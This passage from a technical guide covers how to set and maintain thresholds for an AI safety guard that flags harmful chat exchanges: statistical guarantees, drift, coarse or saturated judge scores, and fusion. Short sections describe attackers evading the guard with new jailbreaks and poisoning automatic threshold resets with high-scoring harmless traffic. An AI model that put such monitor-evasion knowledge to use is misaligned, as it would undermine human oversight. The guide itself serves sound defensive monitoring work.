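All three rules can limit misses if they are applied to the harmful exchanges instead of the benign ones. The table shows how many of the 60 harmful exchanges the guard may miss under various caps on the miss rate.

| Cap on the miss rate | Misses allowed by an average guarantee | Misses allowed by a 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 6 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 |
| 5% | 2 | 0 |
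| 1% | not possible | not possible |

Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 harmful exchanges, one fewer than the 60 available. A 1% cap would require 299, and finding that many in random traffic would mean reading about three million exchanges. At a threshold of 0.70, the guard misses 6 of the 60, so its measured recall is 90%, but its guaranteed recall is only 80%.

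Medical researchers have the same problem with rare diseases. Tong, Xia and colleagues cite a lung cancer data set with 31 patients who have the rarer of two types, although a 5% cap on misdiagnosing them would require at least 59 such patients. Their alternative method has no minimum sample size, but it assumes that the measurements follow normal distributions. Guard scores often cluster near 0 and 1, so a developer would have little reason to trust a normal distribution in the extremes, where the threshold lies.

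The example's guard can't meet a 1% cap on false positives and a 10% cap on misses, each with 95% confidence. The false-positive cap requires a threshold above all 400 labelled benign exchanges, while the cap on misses requires catching at least 59 of the 60 harmful ones. Even catching 57 requires a threshold of about 0.50, which flags 5% of benign exchanges. Learn-Then-Test would return no setting, so the developer has to relax a cap, improve the sources or, where the result is close, collect more labels.

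### Why the weights need other data

These guarantees hold for any fixed score, including a fused one. Kotte proves this for fusion formulas that don't depend on the labelled examples used to set the threshold. If the developer chose the weights partly because they gave low scores to these 400 benign exchanges, a new benign exchange is more likely to rank near the top than they are, because it had no influence on the weights. Its chance of being flagged is then higher than 4/401.

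Equal weights need no data, so they always satisfy the condition. A strictly increasing calibration map is also harmless, even if the developer fitted it on the same examples, because it doesn't change the ranking. Fitted weights require a separate set of labels, which leaves fewer for setting the threshold.

Gogulapati tested whether a fused score is worth using when labels are scarce. The task was to sort small photographs into ten classes and accept predictions while keeping their error rate at or below 5%, with 95% confidence. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. Distance measures how far an image's internal representation is from the typical one for its predicted class. The fused score combines both with the classifier's top probability, using weights fitted on 1,000 separate images. The table shows the share of test images accepted.

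| Score | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 71% | 81% | 85% |
| Distance | none | none | 62% |
| Fused score | none | 68% | 81% |

The method was close to Learn-Then-Test, with a Bonferroni correction for 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of labels. A threshold passed only if it accepted at least 171 labelled images with no mistakes, or more images if it made any. With only 250 labels, a few confident mistakes were enough to disqualify a score. The accepted test predictions had an error rate of about 2%, well below the 5% cap.

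These results come from one training run on one set of photographs, and all three signals came from the same classifier. A guard's probe and text classifier are likely to complement each other better than these signals do. Still, Kotte found something similar with language models. Fusing several confidence scores improved the ranking in 23 of 34 cases, by an average of only 0.004 in AUROC, and never made it possible to certify a case that could not be certified with one of the scores alone.

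### Valid guarantees for useless guards

A guard that never flags anything satisfies every cap on false positives. The threshold rules set the operating point on the ROC curve but can't improve the curve, so if the score is weak, the threshold is valid but recall is low.

Schirmer and colleagues show this with monitors that check an answer as the model writes it. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as its safety estimate for the answer drops below a threshold. The researchers count errors per answer, not per check. Their thresholds kept false alarms within the chosen limits on two sets of harmful conversations. Recall was close to 100% on the set the classifier had been specially trained for, but stayed below 80% on the other, where the monitor used Llama Guard.

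In a test on mathematics problems, they replaced a dedicated checking model with the answering model's own confidence in its words, which costs almost nothing to compute. At a false-alarm rate of around 30%, the dedicated model caught over 90% of wrong solutions and the cheap signal about 50%. Both thresholds had the same guarantee. (A limit of 30% is also far too loose for a busy chat service.)

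Kotte asks when a guarantee is worth attempting. The preprint tests language models that extract names, answer questions and do similar tasks, and withhold an answer when their confidence is low. If a model is wrong 24% of the time and the target is 10%, any rule has to withhold at least (24 − 10) / (100 − 10) of the answers, or 15.6%. At strict targets, the best of three methods could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, task, score and target. (Kotte calls these methods conformal risk control, but they provide a high-probability guarantee.)

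The simplest of the three methods, based on Hoeffding's inequality, certified only 51 combinations. In the example, it would put the upper limit on the false-positive rate at 6.8% even if the guard flagged none of the 400 benign exchanges. The exact binomial method would put the limit at 0.75%, so it is the better choice for a developer who counts yes-or-no errors.

### When future exchanges differ

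Every guarantee so far assumes that the labelled and future exchanges are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Bista and colleagues show that when this assumption fails, the false-positive rate is at most α + ε. Here ε is the total variation distance between the benign traffic and the labelled benign set, roughly the share of traffic that would have to change to make the two match. With a cap α of 1% and an ε of 2%, the example's guard could produce up to 30,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

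They tested such a change by setting the threshold on legitimate emails from one archive and applying it to another. On Enron emails, GPT-4o's false-positive rate was 0.1% with a threshold from the same archive and 1.7% with a threshold from the other. BERT's rate on the other archive rose from 1.1% to 2.1%.

Thresholds can also fail when data changes over time. When Kotte set thresholds on earlier data and tested them on later data, 15 of 25 configurations exceeded the error target. When the test data came from a different dataset, 14 of 16 did. The second result is weaker evidence about thresholds than it seems, because the models' error rates on the new datasets were 40% to 84% and the target was 10%. Only a rule that withheld a large share of the answers could have met the target.

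One proposed remedy is to adjust the threshold after every observed error. Kotte reports that this reduced failures over time from 15 to 1. The result needs confirmation because, after an error, the preprint's formula lowers the confidence needed to release an answer, so the system would release more answers when it should release fewer.

### A threshold that didn't transfer

In the preprint *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a confidence threshold transfers to new kinds of input. Their guard decides a case itself when its confidence reaches the threshold and otherwise defers to a person or a stronger model. They tuned the threshold on development data so that coverage, the share of cases the guard decides itself, would be at least 80%. They then applied it to three new benchmarks, one of long records of AI agents using tools and two that judge behaviour against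 policies the guard hadn't seen in training.

| Benchmark | Coverage without calibration training | Coverage with it | F1 on accepted cases without it | F1 on accepted cases with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agents) | 34% | 73% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 78% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 41% | 76% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

Without calibration training, the guard would have deferred about 60% of cases instead of the planned 20%. This failure is on the cautious side, but the extra cases would overwhelm a team of reviewers.

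The training used 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. For each version, it compared the guard's confidence with the average probability the guard gave to the correct label on other versions of the same case. It penalised differences of more than five percentage points, and overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence. This lowered the average ECE on the new benchmarks from about 30% to 8%. Temperature scaling, fitted afterwards on the development data, lowered it only to 18%.

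The training hardly changed the guard's F1 over all cases, so it mainly made the confidence scores more consistent across formats. Coverage was still below 80% on all three benchmarks, and the accepted verdicts were less accurate because they included more difficult cases. Pham and colleagues don't claim that the guard can handle entirely new subjects or tools.

### What changes in live use

As Bista and colleagues note, new attacks don't affect the guarantee on false positives, because they don't change benign traffic. But they undermine any guarantee on misses. Attackers look for requests that the guard lets through, so future attacks are not random draws from the same source as the 60 labelled ones. If 30% of attacks switched to a jailbreak that the guard catches only 40% of the time, recall would fall from 90% to 75%.

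A language missing from the labelled set can cause many false alarms for its speakers while barely changing the overall false-positive rate. If 1% of benign traffic is in such a language and the guard flags 30% of that traffic, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.3%.

Reweighting helps when the labelled set includes the language but in the wrong proportion. Feng and colleagues do this for phone apps, weighting each labelled example by its app's share of current use divided by that app's share of the labelled data. If Spanish makes up 5% of the benign labels and 20% of the traffic, each Spanish example gets a weight of four. Reweighting can't help with a language that has no labelled examples, or one where the scores themselves have changed.

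Long contexts affect a classifier's scores differently depending on how it processes the text. A probe that reports its highest score over all the words will raise more false alarms on longer texts, because each extra word is another chance for a high score. Reporting the average instead leads to more misses, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average of a long document. A developer should therefore check error rates on long exchanges separately.

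Updates to the underlying model can affect every exchange at once. In the worst case Shire and Kim measured, an update multiplied a probe's false-positive rate by 15. The guard in the example has a probe on the assistant's activations, so every new version of the assistant also changes the guard. A new version of the judge, or a small edit to its instructions, can have the same effect.

### Detecting drift and resetting the threshold

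A developer can catch many of these changes with a regular routine:

1. Record the version of every source, prompt and weight, and save the text of a fixed set of exchanges with their scores.
2. Rescore the saved exchanges every day and before any update. If their scores change, the guard has changed, whatever the traffic is doing.
3. Track the flag rate and each source's scores on live traffic, with separate figures for languages, lengths and products. Several weeks of history will show how much they normally vary.
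4. When something moves, have people label a random 200 of the flagged exchanges. A lower share of harmful ones points to more false alarms, and a higher share to a wave of attacks.
5. If the threshold needs to change, freeze the whole guard first, then score fresh benign traffic and apply the threshold rule to it.
6. Measure recall on the old harmful examples and on new ones from hired attackers and incident reports.
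7. Run the new threshold in shadow mode before it starts blocking anything.

The order of step 5 follows Bista and colleagues, who require fresh legitimate examples after every change to the scoring model. Rescoring the saved exchanges requires the text of those exchanges, because a probe on the new model can't use activations from the old one.

Each reset also adds another chance of error. If a developer resets the threshold every month with a 95% guarantee, and the resets are independent, the chance that at least one of the 12 thresholds breaks the cap can be as high as 46%. Keeping this chance to 5% over the year requires a 99.6% guarantee each time. For a 1% cap, that takes at least 546 benign exchanges, which unlabelled traffic can easily provide.

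The routine is much weaker against adversaries. At a threshold of 0.70, the guard flags about 10,089 exchanges a day, and random variation moves this number by about 100. If attackers found a jailbreak that got every harmful exchange past the guard, the number of flags would fall by only 90. Watching unlabelled traffic can't reveal this failure, so the developer has to keep testing the guard with new attacks.

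Attackers can also manipulate the reset. Suppose the guard automatically sets its threshold to flag 1% of recent traffic. An attacker could send about 9,000 harmless messages a day that score above 0.90, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 and cutting recall from 90% to 70%. Limiting how many exchanges each account contributes and requiring a person to approve any large change both make this harder.

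More frequent adjustment doesn't solve the problem either. Kotte proves that if a system receives outcomes only for the answers it releases, no procedure that ever releases anything can guarantee its error rate against arbitrary changes. A monitor that also received outcomes for withheld answers stayed within the target on all 16 of Kotte's dataset transfers by withholding any answer it couldn't certify. A guard would need prompt, reliable labels for both blocked and allowed exchanges to do the same, and a service with a million exchanges a day can't get those from human reviewers.

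## Why a threshold cannot be set when scores lack spread

Choosing a threshold means picking one of the operating points a score can produce. With some scores, every available point is unacceptable, and a better selection rule doesn't change that. The table lists four conditions that cause this and what the developer would gain from labelling more exchanges.

| Condition | Example | What more labels can do |
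|---|---|---|
| Few distinct values | A judge that only ever returns 0.0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1.0 | Measure the available operating points better, but add none |
| Saturation | A classifier whose scores nearly all lie next to 0 or 1 | Also measure the available points better |
| Narrow band | A fused score that stays between 0.41 and 0.43 | Place the threshold precisely, until the scores drift |
| No separation | A probe that scores harmful and benign exchanges equally high | Retrain the probe; they can't improve the threshold |

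### A judge with four levels

Suppose the judge in the example returns only four different scores on the labelled set.

| Score | Benign exchanges | Harmful exchanges | False-positive rate with the threshold here | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 | 45 | 2% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 6 | 5% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 5 | 25% | 93% |
| 0.0 | 300 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

A threshold of 0.95 flags the same exchanges as a threshold of 1.0, so these four rows cover every threshold that flags anything. A 1% cap allows four false alarms among the 400 benign exchanges, but the strictest threshold produces eight, so the only way to meet the cap is to flag nothing.

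The judge still ranks exchanges well. Its AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.935. But eight benign exchanges share the top score with 45 harmful ones, and a threshold can't divide a tie. (Flagging a random half of the top level would give a 1% false-positive rate and 37.5% recall, but attackers could simply retry.)

Recalibration doesn't help, because a strictly increasing map changes the four score values but keeps their order, and the same 53 exchanges still share the highest one. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* states the general rule that a calibrated score with four values still has four thresholds.

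More labels could at most show that a smaller share of benign traffic scores 1.0 than the sample suggests. If the true share were only 1%, a sample of 400 would contain eight or more exchanges that score 1.0 about 5% of the time. Counting the 1.0s in a day's unlabelled traffic would settle whether the share is smaller.

The judge is less of a problem for a developer who weighs misses against false alarms instead of setting a cap. A score of 1.0 has a likelihood ratio of 75%/2%, or 37.5, so an exchange with that score in live traffic has a 0.37% probability of being harmful. Flagging these exchanges is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 270 times as bad as a false alarm. Also flagging exchanges that score 0.9 is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 3,000 times as bad. A developer who considers a miss 300 times as bad and one who considers it 2,900 times as bad therefore get the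 same threshold and the same 20,000 false alarms a day.

### What the fitting steps do with such scores

Fitting software usually accepts scores like these, and its output can look reasonable.

If a source gives all 460 exchanges the same score, Platt scaling assigns each one a 13% probability of being harmful, which is the share of the 460 that are harmful. The data cannot determine the slope and the constant, because many pairs produce 13% at that one score. If an update later moves the score from 0.10 to 0.12, the new probability depends on which pair the software returned.

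Isotonic regression maps the judge's four levels to probabilities of 85%, 33%, 5.9% and 1.3%, which are the shares of harmful exchanges at each level. For a classifier that returns only 0 and 1, it produces at most two distinct probabilities.

Logistic regression gives a near-constant source an unstable weight, because one label can change whether the source dominates the fused score or barely affects it. Suppose a judge gives 457 exchanges a score of 0.10 and three a score of 0.90, and two of those three are harmful. A regression fitted on this judge alone estimates that a score of 0.90 multiplies the odds of harm by about 14, with an approximate 95% interval of 1.2 to 150. If only one of the three had been harmful, the estimate would have been about 3. If all three had been harmful, an unpenalised fit would have increased the weight without limit.

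If the 5th and 95th percentiles of such a source are both 0.10, quantile normalisation divides by zero. If they are 0.100 and 0.102, it stretches a difference of 0.002 across the whole scale, along with any noise in the score.

Perfect separation on a small labelled set also leaves the threshold undetermined. Suppose every benign exchange scores 0.30 or less and every harmful one scores 0.80 or more. Any threshold above 0.30 and up to 0.80 makes no errors, so total cost, F1 and Youden's index are the same for all of them, and the result depends on the software's tie-breaking rule. If 3,000 of a day's million exchanges in live use score between 0.30 and 0.80, the lowest of these thresholds flags 3,000 more exchanges than the highest. More labels do help here, provided the developer labels exchanges that score in this gap.

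### Measuring how coarse a score is

Real judges can be as coarse as the invented judge. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark Thai bar-exam essays in half-point steps. In one comparison, all 15 of its marks were either 3.5 or 7.5. A larger set of 150 marks had only those two values and a handful of 1.5s and 5.5s. The model's written explanations were coherent, so reading them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

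*The Score Granularity Gap* measured the confidence that nine language models stated on three sets of yes-or-no questions, in 25 combinations of model and dataset. The models used between one and 13 distinct confidence levels, with a median of six. In a typical combination, 58% of the cases shared the most common level. GPT-4o-mini ranked the cases in one dataset very well but used two levels to do so. GPT-5-nano used a single level on all three datasets.

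These counts treat a confident "yes" and a confident "no" as one level, because the study's rule accepts either. A guard's threshold acts only on the probability of harm, so the same answers can give it up to about twice as many levels. GPT-4o-mini's two levels, for example, came from four probabilities. But the additional levels are on the "benign" side of 0.5, where they are little use to a developer who needs a strict threshold. The exact counts also may not carry over to a guard, because the questions were not about safety and about two-thirds of the correct answers belonged to the positive class.

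A count of distinct values exaggerates how fine a score is, because a value that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs thousands of times. The number of effective levels corrects for this:

effective levels = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of exchanges at each value, and the sum in brackets is the chance that two randomly chosen exchanges have the same score. A score that uses ten values equally often has ten effective levels. On benign exchanges, the four-level judge has 1 / (0.02² + 0.03² + 0.20² + 0.75²), or about 1.7 effective levels.

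*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on three language-model judges. Each judge rated the quality of the same 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats.

| Format | Values available | Values used | Effective levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 2 | 1.7–2.0 |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.3–4.2 |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 33–37 | 7.0–9.9 |

A second measure, based on entropy, gives 9 to 12 effective levels for the scale from 0 to 100. By either measure, that scale has two or three times as many effective levels as the scale from 1 to 5, rather than 20 times as many. One judge gave 70% of the answers a score of 85, 75, 65 or 45.

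Effective levels also depend much less on sample size than distinct values do. When the researchers kept only a third of the answers, one judge's distinct values fell from 37 to about 28, but its effective levels stayed at 7.0. A count of distinct values from 460 exchanges will therefore usually be lower than the same score's count in a day's traffic.

Gondara and colleagues attribute 97% of the variation in ties to the format and less than 1% to the choice of judge. They acknowledge that this result is partly built in, since a judge with only two possible answers can't avoid ties. Judges using the same format can still differ greatly. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The GPT-OSS judges used much of the range, while the Qwen3 judges mostly gave scores near 10.

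Much of the coarseness comes from reducing the judge's uncertainty to one number. A judge that assigns 99% probability to a score of 8 and one that splits its probability almost evenly between 8 and 9 can both output 8. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that taking the most likely score can lose such differences.

The clearest evidence on safety data comes from Chegini and colleagues. They used the reasoning model QwQ-32B to score the same texts in two ways, from its next-word probabilities and from a confidence score between 0 and 100 that it generated as text. The table shows recall with reasoning switched off, at a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

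| Test set | Next-word probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 94.9% | 0% |
| WildGuard prompts | 54.1% | 35.4% |
| BeaverTails | 20.0% | 0% |
| Average of all nine sets | 30.6% | 10.0% |

Stated confidence had zero recall on five of the nine sets, even though the two scores ranked the texts similarly, with an average correlation above 0.8. The paper attributes the zero recall to stated confidence taking only a few values, too few to adjust the threshold finely enough. The judge in the example states its confidence in the same way.

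None of these overall measures can replace checking the highest benign scores. A keyword rule has only two values, but it meets a 1% cap if it fires on 0.5% of benign exchanges. A classifier with a million distinct values doesn't meet the cap if 2% of benign exchanges score exactly 1, its highest score.

### How reasoning pushes scores to the ends

Chegini and colleagues found that recall fell from 40.0% to 13.8% when their fine-tuned classifier reasoned before answering. The drop resulted from saturation, as most of the classifier's scores with reasoning were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Without reasoning, more scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong answers had less extreme scores.

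Results on some test sets were much worse than the average. On XSTest, the reasoning classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful texts at the default threshold and flagged 17.9% of the benign ones. At a false-positive rate of 1% it caught none, and even at 5% it caught only 2.6%. Nearly all the harmful texts must therefore have scored no higher than a small group of benign texts that the classifier had wrongly given high scores.

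To find out how this happens, the researchers stopped the reasoning after each token, asked for an immediate verdict and recorded the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless text, this probability rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. The average over all false positives also rose steadily, for several models and on two kinds of task.

Part of that rise is a selection effect. A false positive is a text that ended above 50%, so an average over false positives has to end high. The rise doesn't show that reasoning makes most harmless texts look dangerous. In the same study, reasoning cut the false alarms of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by more than half. The model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts without reasoning. With reasoning, it correctly classified 705 of these as safe but wrongly flagged 63 others. The remaining false alarms tend to have scores near 1, however, so a threshold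 strict enough to exclude them also misses harmful texts.

Reasoning can also improve recall at a strict threshold. When QwQ-32B judged whether answers about COVID-19 matched their source documents, its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. According to the paper, the model's default false-positive rate on this set was only 2.4%, so there were few confident errors to limit recall.

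Na reports an even more extreme case in GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a reasoning guard compared with ResponseGuard, where 99.8% of scores were 0 or 1. With false positives limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na's earlier preprint, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), found that a text guard's reasoning overturned its initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs. On the rest, the reasoning mostly justified a decision the model had already reached. Both preprints promote guards that don't reason, and the ResponseGuard comparison omits ResponseGuard's own recall at the 1% limit. Still, the results agree with those from Apple.

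Guards that don't reason can be overconfident too, as Lek and colleagues found with Qwen3Guard.

Moving the threshold changes few of a saturated guard's decisions. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, the precision and recall of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 changed considerably with the threshold. Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model used without fine-tuning, tended to flag too much, and its precision and recall barely changed. Such a flat curve means that few exchanges have scores between the thresholds tried, but a developer could mistake it for robustness.

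Rounding sometimes hides a good ranking in saturated scores. For example, 0.99998 and 0.9999997 both round to 1.0000 at four decimal places. *The Score Granularity Gap* found that 65% to 94% of the confidence values computed from two models' next-word probabilities were above 0.99, where such rounding creates many ties.

Rounding can also erase the differences between scores. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025), a paper on search engines, shows that 16-bit number formats can give different logits the same score. In bfloat16, a format common in AI, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so the sigmoid of any logit above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1. Because the format is much finer near 0, the ties appear among the exchanges most likely to be harmful, where different scores are needed to set a threshold with a low false-positive rate.

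### How fusion can destroy spread

A fused score can saturate even when the scores it combines are well spread. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), a preprint from a legal AI company, tested several fusion rules on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. To predict whether the court had found a violation, a model scored each paragraph of the facts, and a fusion rule combined these scores, typically 20 to 25 per case.

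One rule treated every paragraph as independent evidence and multiplied the likelihood ratios. The court had found a violation in 89.8% of the training cases, so the starting odds were 8.8 to 1. Under this rule, a paragraph counts in favour of a violation only if its score is above 0.898. A paragraph with a score of 0.70 has odds of 2.33 and a likelihood ratio of 2.33/8.8, or 0.27. If a case has 25 such paragraphs, the rule gives a violation a probability of about 3 in 100 trillion, although every paragraph scored well above 0.5.

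In a real case from the study, Claude Opus 4.8 gave nine paragraphs scores from 0.56 to 0.97, with an average of 0.79. The court had found a violation, but multiplying the likelihood ratios gave a probability of 0.12.

Saka reports that, across the dataset, multiplying about 25 ratios gave 96% of cases a probability of "exactly 0.000". The AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.83 for a simple average of the paragraph scores. Many of those probabilities must have differed after the third decimal place, because if all 96% had been exactly tied, the AUROC would have been at most about 0.54, even on the study's balanced sample. Another table in the preprint lists an AUROC of 0.817 for multiplication, and Saka doesn't explain the difference. The evidence that multiplication saturated the score is therefore stronger than the evidence that it ruined the ranking.

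Another rule, Dempster-Shafer combination, allows part of the belief from each source to be assigned to "don't know". After more than 20 paragraphs, its scores were also close to certainty, often for the wrong answer. Its AUROC was 0.541, barely better than chance. When the system used this score to decide which cases to settle without a person, it settled few and got about three-quarters of them wrong.

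The guard in the example combines only three sources, so it saturates less. If all three give an exchange the capped score of 0.99, adding their logits produces a probability of 0.999999. That is distinct from 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, but it appears as 1.000 in a log with three decimals. A guard that adds evidence from every sentence of a long conversation is much closer to Saka's situation.

Taking the maximum can also hide differences that a good score captures. If the four-level judge is one of the sources, at least 2% of benign exchanges have a maximum of 1.0, however finely the classifier and the probe distinguish between them. No threshold on the maximum can then meet a 1% cap.

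### Narrow bands and small drifts

A score is difficult to use if its values are all close together, even if it can take thousands of distinct values. Suppose the fused scores of benign exchanges follow a normal curve with a mean of 0.420 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so about 95% of them lie between 0.41 and 0.43. A threshold of 0.4316 flags 1%. If a new version of the judge then raises every fused score by 0.005, the guard flags 9.2%, or 92,000 benign exchanges a day instead of 10,000. If the standard deviation were 0.05 and the threshold were again set to flag 1%, the same change would raise the rate only to 1.3%.

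The spread of the scores matters only relative to the drift, so multiplying every score by ten wouldn't help, because the drift would also be ten times larger. In Shire and Kim's worst case, the false positive rate jumped from 1% to 15%. If the probe scores they studied were roughly normal, that jump would correspond to a shift of only 1.3 standard deviations.

Minor changes to a judge can shift its scores substantially. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the range of numbers a judge could use, then converted all the scores to a common scale. 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those given on a five-point scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. A developer who changes the judge's scale from 1–5 to 0–100 therefore can't just convert the old threshold.

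Even an unchanged judge can give different scores to the same text. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each answer ten times, with some randomness in their choice of words. The ratings varied and clustered near the top of the scale, so small inconsistencies had a large effect.

Switching that randomness off doesn't make the scores perfectly repeatable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a preprint on guards for AI agents, notes that Anthropic's service doesn't give exactly identical results even at a temperature of zero. The overall error measure stayed between 0.372 and 0.378 across three runs. But that measure averages over many thresholds, so it can remain stable even when exchanges scored near a given threshold cross it between runs.

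*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) points out that any scale with a finite number of grades hides some changes within a grade, so the four-level judge could drift for months without any visible effect. If the 12 benign exchanges at 0.9 then moved up to 1.0, the false-positive rate at the strictest threshold would jump from 2% to 5%.

### Scores that vary but don't separate

Some guards produce scores that have plenty of spread but don't depend on whether the exchange is harmful. At a false-positive rate of 1%, such a guard catches about 1% of attacks, or one a day in the example, which is no better than flagging at random.

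*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) reports an example on ATBench, the set of AI-agent records that Pham and colleagues also used. The untrained version of a model called Kev had an AUROC of 0.457, with a 95% interval of 0.384 to 0.531, which includes the 0.5 of a random ranking. After training on labelled examples, its AUROC was 0.938.

The labels helped because training on them changed the model. Using them only to choose a threshold for the original scores would not have helped. The developer in the example may have too few harmful exchanges to train a source this well.

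### Checks before setting a threshold

The developer can test for all four conditions with the labelled set and some unlabelled traffic.

1. Count the distinct values and find the largest tie in a day's traffic. Use the exact numbers that the live guard compares with its threshold, because a log may round them. On the labelled set, the four-level judge gives 304 of the 460 exchanges the same score.
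2. List the ten highest benign scores. With 400 benign exchanges and a 1% cap, no threshold that flags anything can meet the cap on this set if five or more share the top score and no harmful exchange scores higher.
3. Count the harmful exchanges that score above the fifth-highest benign one. This gives the recall at the 1% cap.
4. Calculate each source's AUROC. With 60 harmful and 400 benign exchanges, a source that guesses at random will get between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of samples, so a result in that range is no evidence that the source works.
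5. Score the same exchanges twice, then again after a trivial edit to the judge's instructions. If the share of traffic above the threshold rises from 1% to several per cent, the band is too narrow.
6. Choose the threshold again on 200 bootstrap resamples, and record each threshold with its false-positive rate and recall.

The pattern in the last check helps identify the cause. With the four-level judge and a 1% cap, about 10% of resamples contain four or fewer benign exchanges at 1.0. In those, the developer would choose a threshold of 1.0 and measure recall at around 75%. In the other 90%, the developer would flag nothing. Jumps like this are a sign of large ties. If the thresholds vary widely but produce almost the same errors, they probably lie in a gap with few labelled exchanges. If they differ only in the third decimal place but flag very different shares of live traffic, the scores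 are in a narrow band.

The developer should also try thresholds slightly above and below the chosen one. In a study of extreme scores, *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports a comparison of models that had a positive result at the 97th percentile but at none of the other cut-offs tried, and attributes that result to noise. A guard that meets its targets at 0.70 but not at 0.69 or 0.71 may also do so only because of a few labelled exchanges.

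## Ways to restore spread

A developer can widen the spread of scores by changing the judge, the fusion rule or the final decision step, or by asking more questions. Adding random digits would also make every score different, so the developer first needs a way to check whether the new differences are related to harm.

### Telling useful spread from noise

Suppose the developer adds a random number between 0 and 0.01 to every score from the four-level judge. Almost every exchange now has its own score, so the guard can meet the 1% cap on false positives while still flagging some exchanges. The developer sets the threshold just above the fifth-highest score among the eight benign exchanges that used to share the top score. On average, 25 of the 60 harmful exchanges score above it, so recall at the cap rises from zero to 42%, even though the random numbers contain no information about the exchanges.

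A real remedy has to do better than that, which the developer can test as follows:

1. Collect labelled exchanges that shared a score under the old method, especially the highest score.
2. Pair each harmful one with each benign one, and count how often the harmful one now scores higher. Noise gets about 50%.
3. Add random numbers to the old scores several hundred times, and measure recall at the cap each time. The new score should beat at least 95% of these results.
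4. Score the same exchanges again. If many of the formerly tied ones swap places, the new differences are partly noise.

The top level of the four-level judge holds only 8 benign and 45 harmful labelled exchanges, so in step 2 a random score would get between 28% and 72% in 95% of samples. The developer can narrow this range to between 41% and 59% by comparing the 45 harmful exchanges with 1,000 exchanges from live traffic that also score 1.0. All but about four of the 1,000 will be benign.

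Asking a judge for more decimals can worsen its ranking. When *The Score Granularity Gap* asked for confidences with three decimals, ranking got worse in all six combinations of model and dataset tested. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.94 to 0.58, below the roughly 0.62 expected from a random ranking.

### Reading more from the judge

If the judge's provider reveals next-word probabilities, the developer can use them instead of the stated confidence at no extra cost. The log probability of "unsafe" minus the log probability of "safe" is the judge's log odds of harm. The developer can store this difference unrounded and set the threshold on it, which avoids the ties that rounding creates among probabilities near 1.

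Rescaling the probabilities adds little if thresholds can be set exactly. In *The Score Granularity Gap*, temperature scaling raised the share of cases that GPT-4o-mini could decide alone, with at most 5% errors, from 5% or less to between 63% and 75%. But the study rounded scores and tried thresholds only on a fixed grid, and it notes that exact thresholds would have shown no gain.

The benefit of token probabilities depends on whether the judge reasons first. When QwQ-32B answered directly, token probabilities gave three times the recall of stated confidence at a 1% false-positive rate (see the previous section). When it reasoned first, Chegini and colleagues measured recall of 16.8% with token probabilities and 15.5% with stated confidence. Saturation probably explains most of the lost advantage.

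Changing the instructions recovers some of the loss. Chegini and colleagues told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, this raised QwQ-32B's recall from 21.5% to 40.1% at the same false-positive rate when the model reasoned before answering. Answering without reasoning still worked better overall.

Many providers don't reveal these probabilities. According to the preprint *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's interface for Claude has no option to return them, and OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them.

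For a judge that grades on a scale, the developer can take the expected score instead of the most likely one:

expected score = sum of (each possible score × its probability)

The previous section gave two judgements that both came out as 8, one almost certain and the other split almost evenly between 8 and 9. Their expected scores would be about 8.0 and 8.5.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of chatbot answers for which people had chosen the better one. The expected score agreed with people more often than the other method in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o rated each answer separately and without reasoning, the expected score raised accuracy from 84% to 88%. With Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy from 72% to 79%.

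These gains pass the test for noise. GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied for 17% of pairs, and the expected score favoured the right answer in 72% of those. Llama's were tied for 35% of pairs, and the expected score favoured the right answer in 69% of them. However, the task was to compare answer quality, so the study doesn't show how much recall a guard would gain at a strict threshold.

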